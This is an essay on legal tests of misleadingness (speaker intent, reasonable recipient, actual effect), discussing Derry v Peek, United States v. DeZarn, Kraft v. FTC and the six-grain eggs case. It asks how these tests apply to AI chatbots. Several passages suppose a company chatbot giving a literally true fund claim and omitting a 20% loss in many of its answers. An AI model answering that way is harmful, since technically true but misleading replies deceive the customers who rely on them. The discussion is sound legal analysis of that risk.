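# Speaker intent, reasonable listener and actual effect as legal tests of misleadingness

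## Three legal tests of whether a statement misleads

Many branches of law, including fraud, advertising law, securities regulation, consumer protection and defamation, impose liability for false or misleading statements, but they have no common definition of "misleading". Under an *intent test*, liability depends on what the speaker knew, believed or meant to bring about. Under a *reasonable-recipient test*, it depends on what a reasonable or average member of the audience would have understood. Under an *actual-effect test*, it depends on what real recipients came to believe or do, which lawyers usually prove with a survey or an experiment. Judges and legislators developed these tests for people and companies. The choice of test matters a good deal for AI systems, which now answer questions for millions of users, because lawyers disagree about whether such systems can intend anything.

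The statement "This fund has never lost money in a calendar year" is true of a fund that has existed for one full calendar year, rose in that year, and has since fallen 20%. "Never" covers only one completed year, and the 20% fall doesn't count yet because the current year has not ended.

Suppose a seller who knows about the fall chooses this sentence to keep a buyer from asking about it. The seller loses under an intent test if someone can prove that motive. The seller probably also loses under a reasonable-recipient test, because an ordinary buyer takes "never" to describe a record of several years and takes a boast about past returns to mean that nothing terrible has happened since. The actual-effect test requires evidence of what buyers believed. The sentence misled them if most came away thinking that the fund is old and in good health, but it may have misled hardly anyone if most had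 the price chart open while the seller talked.

Another seller says the same words without having heard of the fall. Under the intent test, she did not mislead buyers about the fall, though a plaintiff could still sue her over the word "never", since she presumably knows that the fund is young. The results of the other two tests don't change, because the words and the buyers are the same.

Suppose a chatbot on the fund company's website writes the sentence in reply to a customer. The reasonable-recipient test gives much the same result as before. The intent test is harder to apply, because a court must first decide whether the relevant state of mind is that of the model, its developer, or the deployer who put it in front of customers. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do,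 so rules that require intent might shield the use of such programs from liability. They would hold the people and companies behind the program to objective standards, such as reasonable care. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, object that courts infer intent from conduct and convict corporations, which have no minds, so legal intent has never been a description of anyone's inner life. On this view, a court could treat a chatbot's conduct as intentional for some purposes and attribute it to a human principal.

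The two positions differ less than they seem to. Ayres and Balkin themselves would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Neither approach requires a court to find a guilty mind in the chatbot, and under both, responsibility for the fund sentence depends on what the company did or failed to do.

### Fault and remedy

The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, grades fault on four levels, which Gervais and Nay list as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The seller who chooses the sentence to hide the fall acts with purpose, ordinarily called intent. A seller who knows that buyers will get the wrong idea, but reads the line because it is in the script, acts with knowledge. Recklessness means speaking without caring whether a statement is true, or ignoring a known risk that it is false. A seller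 who has heard rumours of heavy losses and declines to look at the price is reckless. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, such as skipping a routine price check. Strict liability ranks below all four, and makes the seller liable even if she made every check and the price feed was wrong.

Fraud requires *scienter*, a guilty state of mind, which usually means knowledge or recklessness. It therefore normally covers the seller who ignored the rumours but not the one who skipped the check. A negligence test is in effect no longer a test of intent, because the court compares the seller's conduct with a reasonable person's, whatever she believed.

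How much fault a court requires depends partly on the remedy or punishment at stake. The Georgetown law professor Gregory Klass (2012) illustrates this in *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception* with a false statement that one party to a contract makes to the other. If the speaker was reckless or worse, the victim can sue for deceit and may win punitive damages. A negligent falsehood about something material, meaning something likely to affect the other party's decision, entitles the victim only to compensation. An innocent one only lets the victim out of the contract. Sending the speaker to prison requires greater fault. Klass draws on the legal scholar Samuel Buell, who observed that American fraud statutes define the crime very loosely, and that prosecutors and courts compensate by looking for signs that the defendant knew she was doing wrong, such as efforts to hide it.

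An order to stop burdens the speaker least. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, argued in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that it should be able to get such an order without proving scienter. Aaron supervised two salesmen at a brokerage who were telling investors that a lawn-care company would have a small car on the market within six weeks, though the company had no such plans. The company's lawyer called Aaron twice to complain, and Aaron did almost nothing. The SEC relied on an earlier decision, *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau*, about an investment adviser who bought shares, recommended them to clients and sold when the price rose. In that case, the Court did not require proof of intent to defraud for an order making the adviser disclose the practice, partly because disclosure was such a mild remedy.

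In *Aaron*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted only part of the SEC's argument. It held that Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which bans deceptive devices in securities trading, requires scienter whatever the remedy, because words like "manipulative" and "device" describe deliberate conduct. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers sellers, has three clauses, and the Court held that only the first, on schemes to defraud, requires scienter. The second covers obtaining money through untrue statements or misleading omissions. The third covers any practice that "operates or would operate" as a fraud on the buyer, and the Court read it as a rule about the effect on investors.

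The same section of the statute therefore treats the two fund sellers differently. The seller who hid the fall faces liability under every clause, while the seller who had not heard of it is not liable for a scheme but may still have obtained money by leaving out a material fact. The SEC's defeat on section 10(b) shows that a mild remedy does not lower the level of fault required when the statute's wording calls for a higher one.

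### Klass's three kinds of rule

More broadly, Klass's 2012 article sorts the law of deception by how each rule identifies the conduct it forbids. *Interpretive* rules prohibit false assertions. A judge or jury works out what the words meant, then checks whether that was true. *Purpose-based* rules prohibit acts done for a bad reason, whether or not anyone said anything false. Klass's example is an English shipowner, sued in 1813, who kept a vessel afloat so that the buyer would not see its rotten hull. If he had left it in the water because the dry dock was full, he would not have concealed the rot in the legal sense.

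*Causal-predictive* rules deal with whatever is likely to create or correct false beliefs, and they can ignore whether a statement is true and why it was made. In New York, the drafter of a printed consumer contract cannot introduce it as evidence if the type is smaller than eight points. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer regulator, compared two mortgage disclosure forms by giving about 800 recent borrowers one or the other and counting their correct answers.

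These categories match the three tests only roughly. Purpose-based rules are intent tests, interpretive rules mostly use the understanding of a reasonable recipient, and causal-predictive rules look to effects. The fit is worst for fraud. Klass classifies deceit, the civil claim for fraud, under interpretation, although most people would classify it under intent because the plaintiff has to prove scienter. The court must first find a false statement by asking what the words reasonably meant, and scienter then helps to settle what consequences follow. In a concealment case, there is no false statement to find, and the bad purpose makes the act wrongful in the first place. In ordinary fraud cases, then, courts apply the reasonable-recipient test followed by the intent test, and the defendant is liable only if both are met.

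The fund sentence shows why interpretation has to go beyond literal meaning. Under a literal-meaning rule, such as the one American federal courts apply to perjury, the speaker would not be liable because the sentence is true. Klass (2018), in *The Law of Deception*, contrasts perjury with deceit, where the court looks for the meaning a reasonable person would give the words in the circumstances. He uses the case of a land seller who tells the buyer about two planned roads nearby but leaves out a third that will run through the property. Everything the seller says is true, but the buyer concludes that only two roads are planned.

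In the 2012 article, Klass explains such inferences using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker is being relevant, orderly and as informative as the occasion requires. A fund buyer who assumes this will reason that a candid seller with one year to report would say the shorter and plainer "it went up last year". The buyer will also expect a candid seller who discusses performance to mention a 20% fall.

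The causal-predictive category is wider than the actual-effect test. For example, a rule on type size is based on common sense about what people will read, and nobody has to show that any customer formed a false belief.

Courts also sometimes accept proof of intent in place of proof of actual effect. Under the Lanham Act, the American statute that lets companies sue over their competitors' advertising, a plaintiff who challenges an implied claim usually needs extrinsic evidence (evidence from outside the advertisement), such as a survey. An implied claim is one that the audience takes from a message although the words do not state it. In *U-Haul v. Jartran*, a dispute between two rental companies that Klass discusses, the appeals court excused the plaintiff from this requirement because Jartran had spent heavily on deliberately false price comparisons. The court was willing to presume that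 a company that spends so much to deceive people succeeds, unless the company can show otherwise.

### Where each kind of rule gives out

A purpose-based rule works only where someone can prove the speaker's purpose in court. Klass thinks this leaves a relatively small set of cases. They exclude the seller who had not heard of the fall and, in practice, the seller who hid it but took care not to write down why she used that sentence.

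An interpretive rule applies only to an assertion, express or implied, that someone can show to be false. It therefore does not cover the rotten hull or the sale of a cheap printer that takes expensive cartridges. On one theory that Klass cites, the printer sale leads buyers to misjudge the price without telling them anything untrue. Interpretation also gives only a yes-or-no answer. A court can hold that the fund sentence implies something false, but it needs evidence about effects to measure how much better buyers would have understood a different sentence.

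A test of actual effect avoids both difficulties but has another, because people often form false beliefs without anyone having wronged them. Klass imagines using an umbrella to walk home in Monday's rain and carrying it back to the office on Tuesday. A colleague who knows that he follows the forecast sees the umbrella and wrongly concludes that more rain is coming. He has caused her false belief, but he has not deceived her unless he carried the umbrella to fool her or had a duty to prevent the mistake. An actual-effect test therefore also needs some account of the speaker's duty.

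For AI, the most important limit of causal prediction is that, on Klass's account, it works only on conduct that recurs in much the same form across many transactions. His counterexample is the case of Audrey Vokes, a 51-year-old widow who alleged that a dance school had flattered her over sixteen months into buying 2,302 hours of lessons for just over $31,000. A researcher could test how people respond to the bronze, silver and gold medals the school awarded her, but no field study could recreate the whole relationship, including its history and her emotional state. Good studies are also expensive and worth the money only when they apply to many transactions, whereas a jury can decide what a statement meant within one lawsuit. Finally, people need to know a rule before they act, and a study done after a one-off dealing reaches court comes too late to guide either party.

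An advertisement meets the repetition condition easily because everyone sees the same words. A chatbot may not, because it may word its answer about the fund differently each time, depending on what the customer has just asked, and only some of its answers may mention the fall. A survey of how people understood one answer would provide little evidence of how they would understand the others.

Klass does treat repetition as a matter of degree, however. The same model may produce all thousand answers, and a researcher can ask it the same question as often as they like, unlike a dance instructor. If the model leaves out the fall in 700 of the answers, the omission recurs even though the wording does not. Klass did not have to consider in 2012 whether that is enough repetition.

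If anything, fresh wording makes a chatbot's answers easier to interpret. Klass demands surveys of implied claims in advertising partly because an advertisement is not part of a conversation, so there is no question to read it against. A chatbot's answer does reply to a question, and a court could decide what a reasonable customer would have taken it to mean. But the court would have to do this one answer at a time, which is of little use when there are millions. Testing the system's general tendency to leave things out would cost little per conversation, but the developer may have replaced the model before the results are available.

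## The speaker's state of mind: Derry v Peek and United States v. DeZarn

An intent test requires establishing what the speaker believed, but it doesn't require studying the audience. The modern English rule on when a speaker's belief makes a statement fraudulent comes from Derry v Peek, a dispute about a tramway in Plymouth.

### The tramway prospectus

In 1882, Parliament passed a special Act that let the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company run its carriages by animal power, or by steam with the consent of the Board of Trade, the government department that supervised tramways. In February 1883, the directors issued a prospectus inviting the public to buy shares. It said that the Act gave the company "the right to use steam or mechanical motive power" and that this should save a good deal of money. The paragraph making this claim did not mention that the Board had to consent.

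Sir Henry Peek said he believed the right was absolute when he bought shares. The company laid its tracks, but the Board allowed steam on only certain portions of them, and the company went into liquidation. In 1885, Peek sued five of the directors for deceit. The trial judge believed the directors and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal held them liable, without calling them liars, because they had no reasonable ground for believing what they had said.

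In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored the trial judge's ruling. Lord Herschell, who gave the main opinion, held that a plaintiff can prove fraud by showing that the speaker made a false statement knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, without caring whether it was true. He regarded the third route as an example of the second, since a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true cannot really believe it. An honest belief therefore defeats the claim. Someone who knowingly tells a falsehood for another person to act on commits fraud whatever her motive, even if she wishes that person no harm.

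Herschell thought the Court of Appeal had confused two kinds of carelessness. Lord Justice Cotton had treated speaking without caring whether a statement is true as the same as speaking without reasonable grounds for believing it. But a director who checks a fact badly still forms a belief about it, even if on poor grounds. Herschell's recklessness is also narrower than the Model Penal Code's, because ignoring a known risk is not enough. A director who knew that the Board might refuse, but sincerely thought it wouldn't, had an honest belief.

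That was more or less the directors' position, and Herschell went through each director's evidence. Wilde, a barrister who also sat on the board of a London tramway company, knew about the consent requirement. But the Board of Trade had seen plans that included steam and had not objected, so he took its consent for granted. Pethick thought the Board could not refuse once the company had met its reasonable requirements. Moore had gathered from the company's solicitors that everything was in order. Wakefield presumed that consent would follow from the Act, and Derry, whose evidence was confused, said he had not thought about the question when the company issued the prospectus. Even General Hutchinson, who reported on the line to the Board of Trade and obviously knew the Act, wrote that it gave the company authority to use mechanical power over its whole system.

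Lord Bramwell went further. He accepted that the directors knew the true position, and therefore knew that what they said was untrue, but he still found no fraud. He reasoned that a person may know a fact without having it in mind when she speaks, or may see no point in mentioning it. He added that the truth would have served the directors just as well, since they could have said that they needed the Board's consent and expected to get it, and Peek's own evidence suggested that he would have been content with that. If a speaker who knows a fact can be innocent because she did not have it in mind, then "knowingly" has to mean something close to conscious awareness at the moment of speaking, which is even harder for a plaintiff to prove.

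The other two tests might have produced different results on the same facts. Lord Halsbury thought the prospectus was likely to mislead prospective investors, who would know nothing of the technicalities. On that view, the directors would have lost under a reasonable-recipient test, although Lord FitzGerald considered the statement true in a popular or business sense. Peek might have lost under an actual-effect test. Halsbury had considerable doubt that the steam paragraph had induced Peek to invest, partly because he did not believe that anyone could say which fact in a prospectus had persuaded them. Bramwell thought Peek was an honest witness but did not believe that the misstatement had influenced him.

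### The Directors Liability Act 1890

Herschell reached his conclusion with some reluctance. He saw much to be said for making directors liable when they failed to take reasonable care over a prospectus, but he thought Parliament should create that liability openly, rather than judges creating it by describing careless people as fraudulent.

The following year, Parliament passed the Directors Liability Act 1890, which required directors and promoters to compensate people who bought shares relying on a prospectus and lost money because of an untrue statement in it. For an ordinary statement of fact, a director could avoid liability by proving that he had believed it, on reasonable grounds, until the company allotted the shares. Separate defences covered statements taken from experts and official documents.

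The Act changed the burden of proof as well as the standard. Peek had to show that the directors lacked an honest belief, but a later investor could show that the statement was untrue, and the directors then had to justify themselves. Even under the Act, Peek might not have won. The Court of Appeal thought the directors' grounds inadequate, but Herschell was strongly convinced that a reasonable man in their position might well have believed what they said they believed.

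### A question about the wrong year

In *Derry*, the parties roughly agreed on what the directors had said and disputed whether they believed it. In *United States v. DeZarn*, a perjury case from Kentucky, the court first had to consider what the speaker had in mind to work out what his words referred to.

In May 1990, Billy Wellman, an officer in the Kentucky National Guard, held a "Preakness Party", named after the horse race. Sixty guests came. Brereton Jones, a candidate for governor, made a short speech, and Robert DeZarn, who had helped plan the event, collected contributions to Jones's campaign. In June 1991, Wellman gave a dinner for six, including DeZarn, where they watched a different race on television. Jones did not attend, and nobody raised money.

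Jones won the election and put DeZarn in command of the Guard. In 1992, a board that DeZarn had appointed removed an unusually large number of officers, and several complained that they had lost their posts for not supporting Jones. An Army investigator, Colonel Tripp, questioned DeZarn under oath. Tripp mistakenly said that Wellman had held the Preakness Party in 1991, and asked whether DeZarn had attended. DeZarn said that he had, that it was "absolutely not" a political fundraiser, and that he had seen no contributions and was aware of none.

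Prosecutors charged DeZarn with perjury. He replied that the year in the question had made him think of the dinner, and that his denials were true of the dinner. This could have been a complete defence. According to *Elements Of Perjury*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual page, the prosecution must prove that the witness knew the statement was false and did not make it through confusion, mistake or faulty memory. The jury still convicted DeZarn, and the judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison and a $5,000 fine.

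In *United States v. DeZarn* (1998), the Sixth Circuit upheld DeZarn's perjury conviction. The court held that perjury depends on what the witness understood the question to mean as well as on how clearly the questioner put it. If a question contains a mistake but the witness knows what the questioner is asking about, a jury may judge the answer by that understanding. The court kept an exception for questions that are truly ambiguous or that actually mislead the witness. It had earlier reversed the conviction of a Mrs Wall because the prosecution had no evidence of what the question meant to her when she answered it.

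Part of DeZarn's testimony was false whichever party he had in mind, as the court pointed out in a footnote. He had told Tripp that he knew Jones was invited but couldn't remember whether he came, and Wellman had not invited Jones to the dinner. *DeZarn* is therefore an imperfect example of a conviction for literally true answers, although the court's main reasoning would support such a conviction.

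The U.S. Supreme Court has set limits on punishing such answers. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), it reversed the perjury conviction of a man who, asked whether he had ever had Swiss bank accounts, truthfully said that his company once had one and left out his own. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), it likewise held that a ban on false statements to the federal deposit insurer does not cover statements that are misleading but true, though a court must read the words in context. Thompson had borrowed $219,000 in three loans but mentioned only the first, for $110,000. He conceded that his words would have been false in reply to the question "did you borrow $269,000?"

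The Sixth Circuit distinguished *Bronston* because Bronston had not answered the question, so his listener had to infer a "no". DeZarn had said "no" outright, and the only uncertainty was what he was denying. The distinction is sound as far as it goes, but it favours a practised evader who changes the subject over a witness who gives a straight answer to a badly framed question.

### Proof without a confession

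DeZarn never admitted that he had understood Tripp, so the prosecution proved it with circumstantial evidence, most of which concerned how improbable his account was. Other witnesses had described the same party whether investigators dated it to 1990, to 1991 or not at all. Guard members had gossiped about the party, and newspapers had written about it two months before the interview. One article quoted DeZarn as saying that he had attended and seen no fundraising. He could hardly have forgotten whether a future governor had been one of six people at dinner. When Tripp then asked whether attendance had affected his decisions about which officers to keep, DeZarn said no, because he didn't know who had been invited, which makes sense for a party of sixty but not for three couples who knew one another.

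Herschell had explained in *Derry* that a court need not accept a speaker's word about her own belief. It asks whether a reasonable person with her knowledge and in her circumstances would have been likely to believe the same thing. Reasonableness therefore enters an intent test only as evidence of what the speaker believed. A judge may think a belief foolish and still accept that the speaker held it, or may find it so baseless that the speaker cannot have held it.

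Access to the facts is usually the strongest evidence of what a speaker knew. DeZarn had planned the fundraising and taken the cheques. Having the means of finding out is weaker evidence, since people often fail to read what is in front of them. But Herschell would have treated a speaker who shut her eyes to the facts, or purposely avoided asking, as just as fraudulent as a liar.

A motive to mislead proves less than it seems to, because nearly all sellers want buyers to think well of what they are selling. Four of the five tramway directors had improperly taken money from the company's promoters, and Bramwell thought that being safe from loss might have made them less careful. Herschell said he was inclined to examine those four severely. Wilde approved the same paragraph but had taken no money, so he offers a rough comparison. If he believed the claim without that incentive, the payments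 were not needed to explain why the others went along with it.

Concealment can prove both knowledge and purpose. Klass cites *Salzman v. Maldaver*, a Michigan case in which a seller allegedly put undamaged aluminium plates on top of each bundle to hide the corroded ones underneath. A seller who did this must have known which plates were corroded. The tramway directors, by contrast, could argue that they hid nothing, because the prospectus referred readers to the special Act, which contained the condition about consent.

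Courts also infer a person's intent from what he did later, and this can go badly wrong. Klass mentions the economist Jennifer Roback's account of how Southern lawmakers used the law of promissory fraud to bind Black workers to their employers. An Alabama statute presumed that a worker who took an advance on his wages and left without repaying it had intended fraud from the start. The statute nominally had an intent test, but this presumption let a jury convict a man for leaving his job. Alonzo Bailey took a $15 advance for a year's farm work and left after little more than a month. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the statute down as a form of forced labour.

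### What a company knows

A company has no beliefs apart from those of the people who work for it. When an officer makes a statement on the company's behalf knowing that it is false, courts attribute both the statement and the knowledge to the company. They disagree about what to do when one employee makes the statement and only another knows it is false.

In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the English Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining one person's innocent knowledge with another's innocent statement. The owner of a bungalow knew that builders had repeatedly underpinned it. The estate agent praised it to the buyers without knowing this, and the owner had not prompted the agent to do so.

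An American appeals court took the opposite approach in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a prosecution for failing to report large cash withdrawals. A customer had repeatedly taken out more than $10,000 by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, so that if each of three employees knew a different part of the reporting rules, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), a securities fraud case, another appeals court declined to combine employees' knowledge and looked instead to the officials who had made, issued or approved the statement.

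The stricter view fits fraud better. The bank's offence was a failure to report, and a company can fail to report something because its staff never combined what they each knew. Fraud, as Herschell defined it, requires a speaker to say something without believing it. If the sales department sincerely announces that a product is safe while an engineer has a report showing otherwise, combining their knowledge shows that the company had the facts, but not that anyone lied.

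Still, a strict rule need not require the plaintiff to name the liar. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. A court could infer that somebody senior enough to approve the announcement knew it was false, even if nobody could yet say who. Like the inferences in *DeZarn*, this one is drawn from circumstances and does not require pooling. A strict rule also would not protect managers who deliberately kept the engineer's report from the sales staff, since they would know why they had done so. The inference is less useful when a program composed the statement, because perhaps no employee approved or even saw it.

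### The case for requiring intent, and against it

The best argument for an intent test is that calling someone a fraud accuses her of dishonesty. Bramwell objected to making that accusation against people who had merely reasoned badly. He said that believing something without good grounds was a mental failing, not a moral one. Fraud also has heavier consequences than breach of contract. The directors' lawyers argued that a person who breaks a contract has to make good on what she said, whereas one who commits fraud must pay for all the losses her false statement caused.

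An intent test also gives speakers fair warning, because they can usually tell whether they are lying, even when they can't predict how strangers will read a sentence or whether a government department will change its position. Bramwell worried that if investors had a right to hear only true statements, respectable people might stop promoting companies and leave the business to disreputable ones. American defamation law leaves similar room for honest error by requiring public figures to prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

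However, the test can reward ignorance. A director who studied the special Act closely would have been at more risk of liability than one who left the prospectus to the solicitors. Herschell's rule about shutting one's eyes covers people who suspect something and avoid finding out, but not those too incurious to suspect anything. This gives an organisation that wants sincere sales staff some reason to hire incurious people.

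A speaker's state of mind is also hard to prove, even when the speaker testifies. Peek's lawyers cross-examined the directors at length, and the judge believed the directors. Halsbury would have liked to hear from the person who drafted the prospectus and to learn about the discussions that led it to feature steam so prominently, but the court had no such evidence. In Kentucky, one witness told the investigators early on that DeZarn had accepted a contribution at the party. They discounted his account, partly because DeZarn had denied it, and the case revived only after another officer came forward.

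The most serious objection to an intent test is that it can leave misled people with nothing. Peek recovered no damages, and the House of Lords ordered him to pay the directors' costs. His loss on the shares would have been the same if the directors had lied. English law did offer rescission, which can undo a contract even when the misstatement was innocent. Peek first sought it against the company, then dropped that claim and pursued only the directors. But the right to return shares is worth little once the company that issued them has failed.

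The 1890 Act dealt with this problem for prospectuses, while keeping the word "fraud" for dishonest people. But an investor who heard the same claim about steam from a director over dinner would still have had to prove deceit to get damages. Outside contracts and a few special relationships, English judges generally refused damages for honest but careless statements until the House of Lords decided *Hedley Byrne v Heller* in 1963.

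## The reasonable or average consumer: Kraft v. FTC and the six-grain eggs case

A buyer in Sir Henry Peek's position has an easier case under a reasonable-recipient test, because he does not have to prove that anyone was dishonest. But the court must then decide whose understanding counts, since the same words can mislead a careless reader but not a careful one.

For much of the twentieth century, American advertising law protected even careless readers. In *Charles of the Ritz v. FTC* (1944), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered the maker of a face cream called "Rejuvenescence" to stop implying that the cream could make skin young again. The company replied that no straight-thinking person would believe this. A federal appeals court in New York upheld the order, holding that the law protects "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous" and that the FTC did not need to produce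 a customer whom the name had fooled.

Taken literally, this rule would make almost every seller liable, because somebody will misunderstand almost any sentence. The FTC moved away from it in 1963, in a case against Heinz Kirchner, who advertised a swimming aid as invisible. The commissioners said that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and saw no reason to hold bakers liable for that.

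### The 1983 Deception Statement

In its Policy Statement on Deception of October 1983, the FTC defined a practice as deceptive if it involves a representation, omission or other act that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material. Because the act only has to be "likely to mislead", the FTC still doesn't have to find anyone who was actually deceived. But Commissioner Michael Pertschuk complained that the new wording withdrew protection from people who do not act reasonably, who may need it most.

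The change was smaller than the wording suggests, because the Statement allows for more than one reasonable reading of an advertisement. The seller is liable for any of those readings that is false, even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. The Statement does not set a percentage for that minority.

When a seller aims a message at a particular group, such as children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would take it. This can also help the seller, since the FTC judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The claim "This fund has never lost money in a calendar year" might therefore be deceptive in a leaflet for pensioners but not in an email to professional traders, who would look up the price.

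The materiality requirement also gives sellers some protection. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, a submission on a draft FTC policy about AI, points out that in the 1983 Statement the FTC presumes express claims to be material but promises special caution over some implied ones. Under the Statement, the FTC also looks closely before bringing a case about a cheap product that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who disappoints such buyers soon loses them. This reasoning applies less well to Kraft's cheese slices, which are cheap and often bought, because buyers cannot taste how much calcium they contain.

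### Five ounces of milk

In the early 1980s, Kraft Singles, individually wrapped slices of processed cheese, were losing market share. Competitors were selling imitation slices, made mostly of water, vegetable oil, flavourings and added nutrients, and advertising them as cheaper and just as nutritious. Kraft responded with a campaign to explain that Singles cost more because each slice took five ounces of milk to make.

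In the television advertisement "Skimp", a mother admits that she thought of buying something cheaper for her daughter. She says that imitation slices "use hardly any milk", but "Kraft has five ounces per slice". She adds, "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow." On screen, milk fills a glass to a five-ounce mark. In another advertisement, "Class Picture", children pose for a school photograph while an announcer cites a government study on calcium shortages and describes Kraft Singles as "concentrated with calcium".

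Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium. Most imitation slices contained roughly as much calcium as Singles. The FTC found that both advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and that "Skimp" also implied that Singles had more calcium than most imitation slices. Kraft conceded that both claims would be false if it had made them. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, therefore had to consider in *Kraft v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992) whether the advertisements made these claims and whether the claims mattered to buyers.

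The commissioners had interpreted the advertisements by reading them closely. In "Skimp", they relied on the word "has", the repeated figure of five ounces, the word "so", which linked the milk to the child's bones, and the picture of the glass. They found the comparison with imitation slices in the words "hardly any" and "but", and in a shot of a nearly empty glass followed by a full one.

In January 1986, Kraft changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces", and in March 1987 it added small print disclosing that a slice had 70% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. The FTC's administrative law judge, who heard the case first, thought these changes were too confusing and inconspicuous to correct the impression.

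### Kraft's demand for a survey

Kraft's main argument on appeal was that the FTC should have to produce extrinsic evidence, such as a survey, whenever it alleges an implied claim. Kraft accepted that commissioners could read an express claim for themselves, but argued that what people infer beyond the words depends on their education, their experience of the product and where they see the advertisement. It doubted that five commissioners could work out those inferences by watching a commercial, especially when they already knew from the complaint which hidden message to look for. It added that courts usually require extrinsic evidence of implied claims under the Lanham Act.

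The Seventh Circuit rejected the proposed rule because some implied claims are obvious. It gave the example of a manufacturer that names a car the "Miser", shows it driving past one petrol station after another, and calls it inexpensive to run, when it does only ten miles to the gallon. The advertisement gives no mileage figure, but its meaning is clear without a survey. Other implied claims are barely discernible, and the court warned the FTC against going looking for those. It held that commissioners may rely on their own reasoned analysis if a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement".

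The court thought judges need surveys in Lanham Act cases because they know less about advertising than the FTC, which learns from its investigations, rulemaking and settlements. Kraft had disputed the FTC's expertise, pointing out that false advertising was a small part of the agency's work and that the average commissioner served only about four years. The court replied that even a small share of the FTC's work involved a lot of advertising.

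Kraft also argued that companies unable to predict how the FTC would read their ads would be afraid to make truthful comparisons, and that this would violate the First Amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court had largely settled this point in an earlier case about a lawyer named Zauderer, who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees without mentioning that they would still owe costs. The Court held that the state did not need a survey when the possibility of deception was so self-evident.

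The weakness in the Seventh Circuit's rule is that the commissioners themselves decide which claims are reasonably clear. If they are confident in a reading, they don't have to test it, but people who share a misreading may also be very confident. The court provided little independent check. It asked only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's findings, a lenient standard, and it did not examine Kraft's surveys because it had decided that surveys were unnecessary. It did note that the FTC had looked at them after forming its own view and had found fault with some of their methods.

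The court had some sympathy for Kraft on policy, and thought academic writers made a compelling case for using extrinsic evidence as the rule rather than the exception. Judge Manion, who agreed with the result, worried that a company could test an advertisement on consumers, find no false message, spend millions of dollars and then lose because the commissioners saw one. He predicted that cautious companies would switch to advertisements that say almost nothing about the product.

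### What Kraft's intentions counted for

The FTC did not have to prove that Kraft meant to mislead anyone. Sayyed calls it well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability for deception, and cites the FTC's decision against Kraft among his authorities. The directors in *Derry* escaped liability because they believed what they said. Kraft could correctly believe that each slice was made from five ounces of milk and still lose, because the FTC was concerned with what buyers would conclude about calcium.

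An order to stop also placed little burden on Kraft. The court pointed out that the company could still advertise the milk and calcium in its slices if it said that each slice had as much calcium as 3.5 ounces of milk.

A good part of the opinion nevertheless discusses what Kraft knew and wanted, mostly to decide whether the claims were material. The FTC presumes that an implied claim is material if the seller intended to make it, on the sensible theory that companies don't pay for messages they think buyers will ignore. Internal documents showed that Kraft had designed the advertisements to suggest that its slices were better than imitation slices.

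In assessing the comparison with milk, the FTC relied partly on how Kraft had responded to warnings. The ABC television network asked for substantiation before the advertisements ran, and Kraft's own advertising agency urged it to get some. A consumer group later complained. A senior executive still recommended keeping the text unchanged, because the Singles business was growing for the first time in four years, largely thanks to the advertisements. The FTC inferred that Kraft thought the claim was helping to sell cheese.

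Kraft also had a survey in which only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying Singles if they learned about the calcium lost in processing. The FTC preferred another of Kraft's surveys, in which 71% rated calcium as extremely or very important in their decision to buy. The court accepted the FTC's inference, which had support from experts who agreed that consumers would rather have all the calcium than 70% of it. They surely would, but the 1.7% figure bears more directly on whether the falsehood changed what people bought. Kraft would have had a much better chance under an actual-effect test that required lost or altered purchases.

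Intent also affected the remedy. The administrative law judge had treated the campaign as an isolated response to competition and limited his order to cheese slices. The commissioners considered the violation serious and deliberate, and extended the order to all of Kraft's cheese products, including Philadelphia cream cheese. The court upheld the wider order.

### The six-grain eggs

The German company Gut Springenheide sold eggs in packs labelled "6-Korn – 10 frische Eier" ("six-grain – 10 fresh eggs"). The company said the six cereals made up 60% of the hens' feed. Each pack also contained a slip of paper praising the feed's effect on the eggs. In 1989, after several warnings, the local food inspectors told the company to remove the description and the slip, and in 1990 the authorities fined its director, Rudolf Tusky.

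Two German courts sided with the inspectors. The second court thought that a significant proportion of consumers would wrongly believe that the hens ate nothing but the six cereals and that the eggs were special in some way. The company objected that the court had no expert evidence that anyone was misled.

Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the European Court of Justice to interpret the European regulation on egg marketing. It wanted to know whether a court had to find out what consumers actually expected, with a survey if necessary, or whether "the purchaser" was a legal concept that judges could interpret without regard to real shoppers. It also asked whether, if real expectations counted, courts should consider an informed average consumer or a casual one, and what percentage had to be misled.

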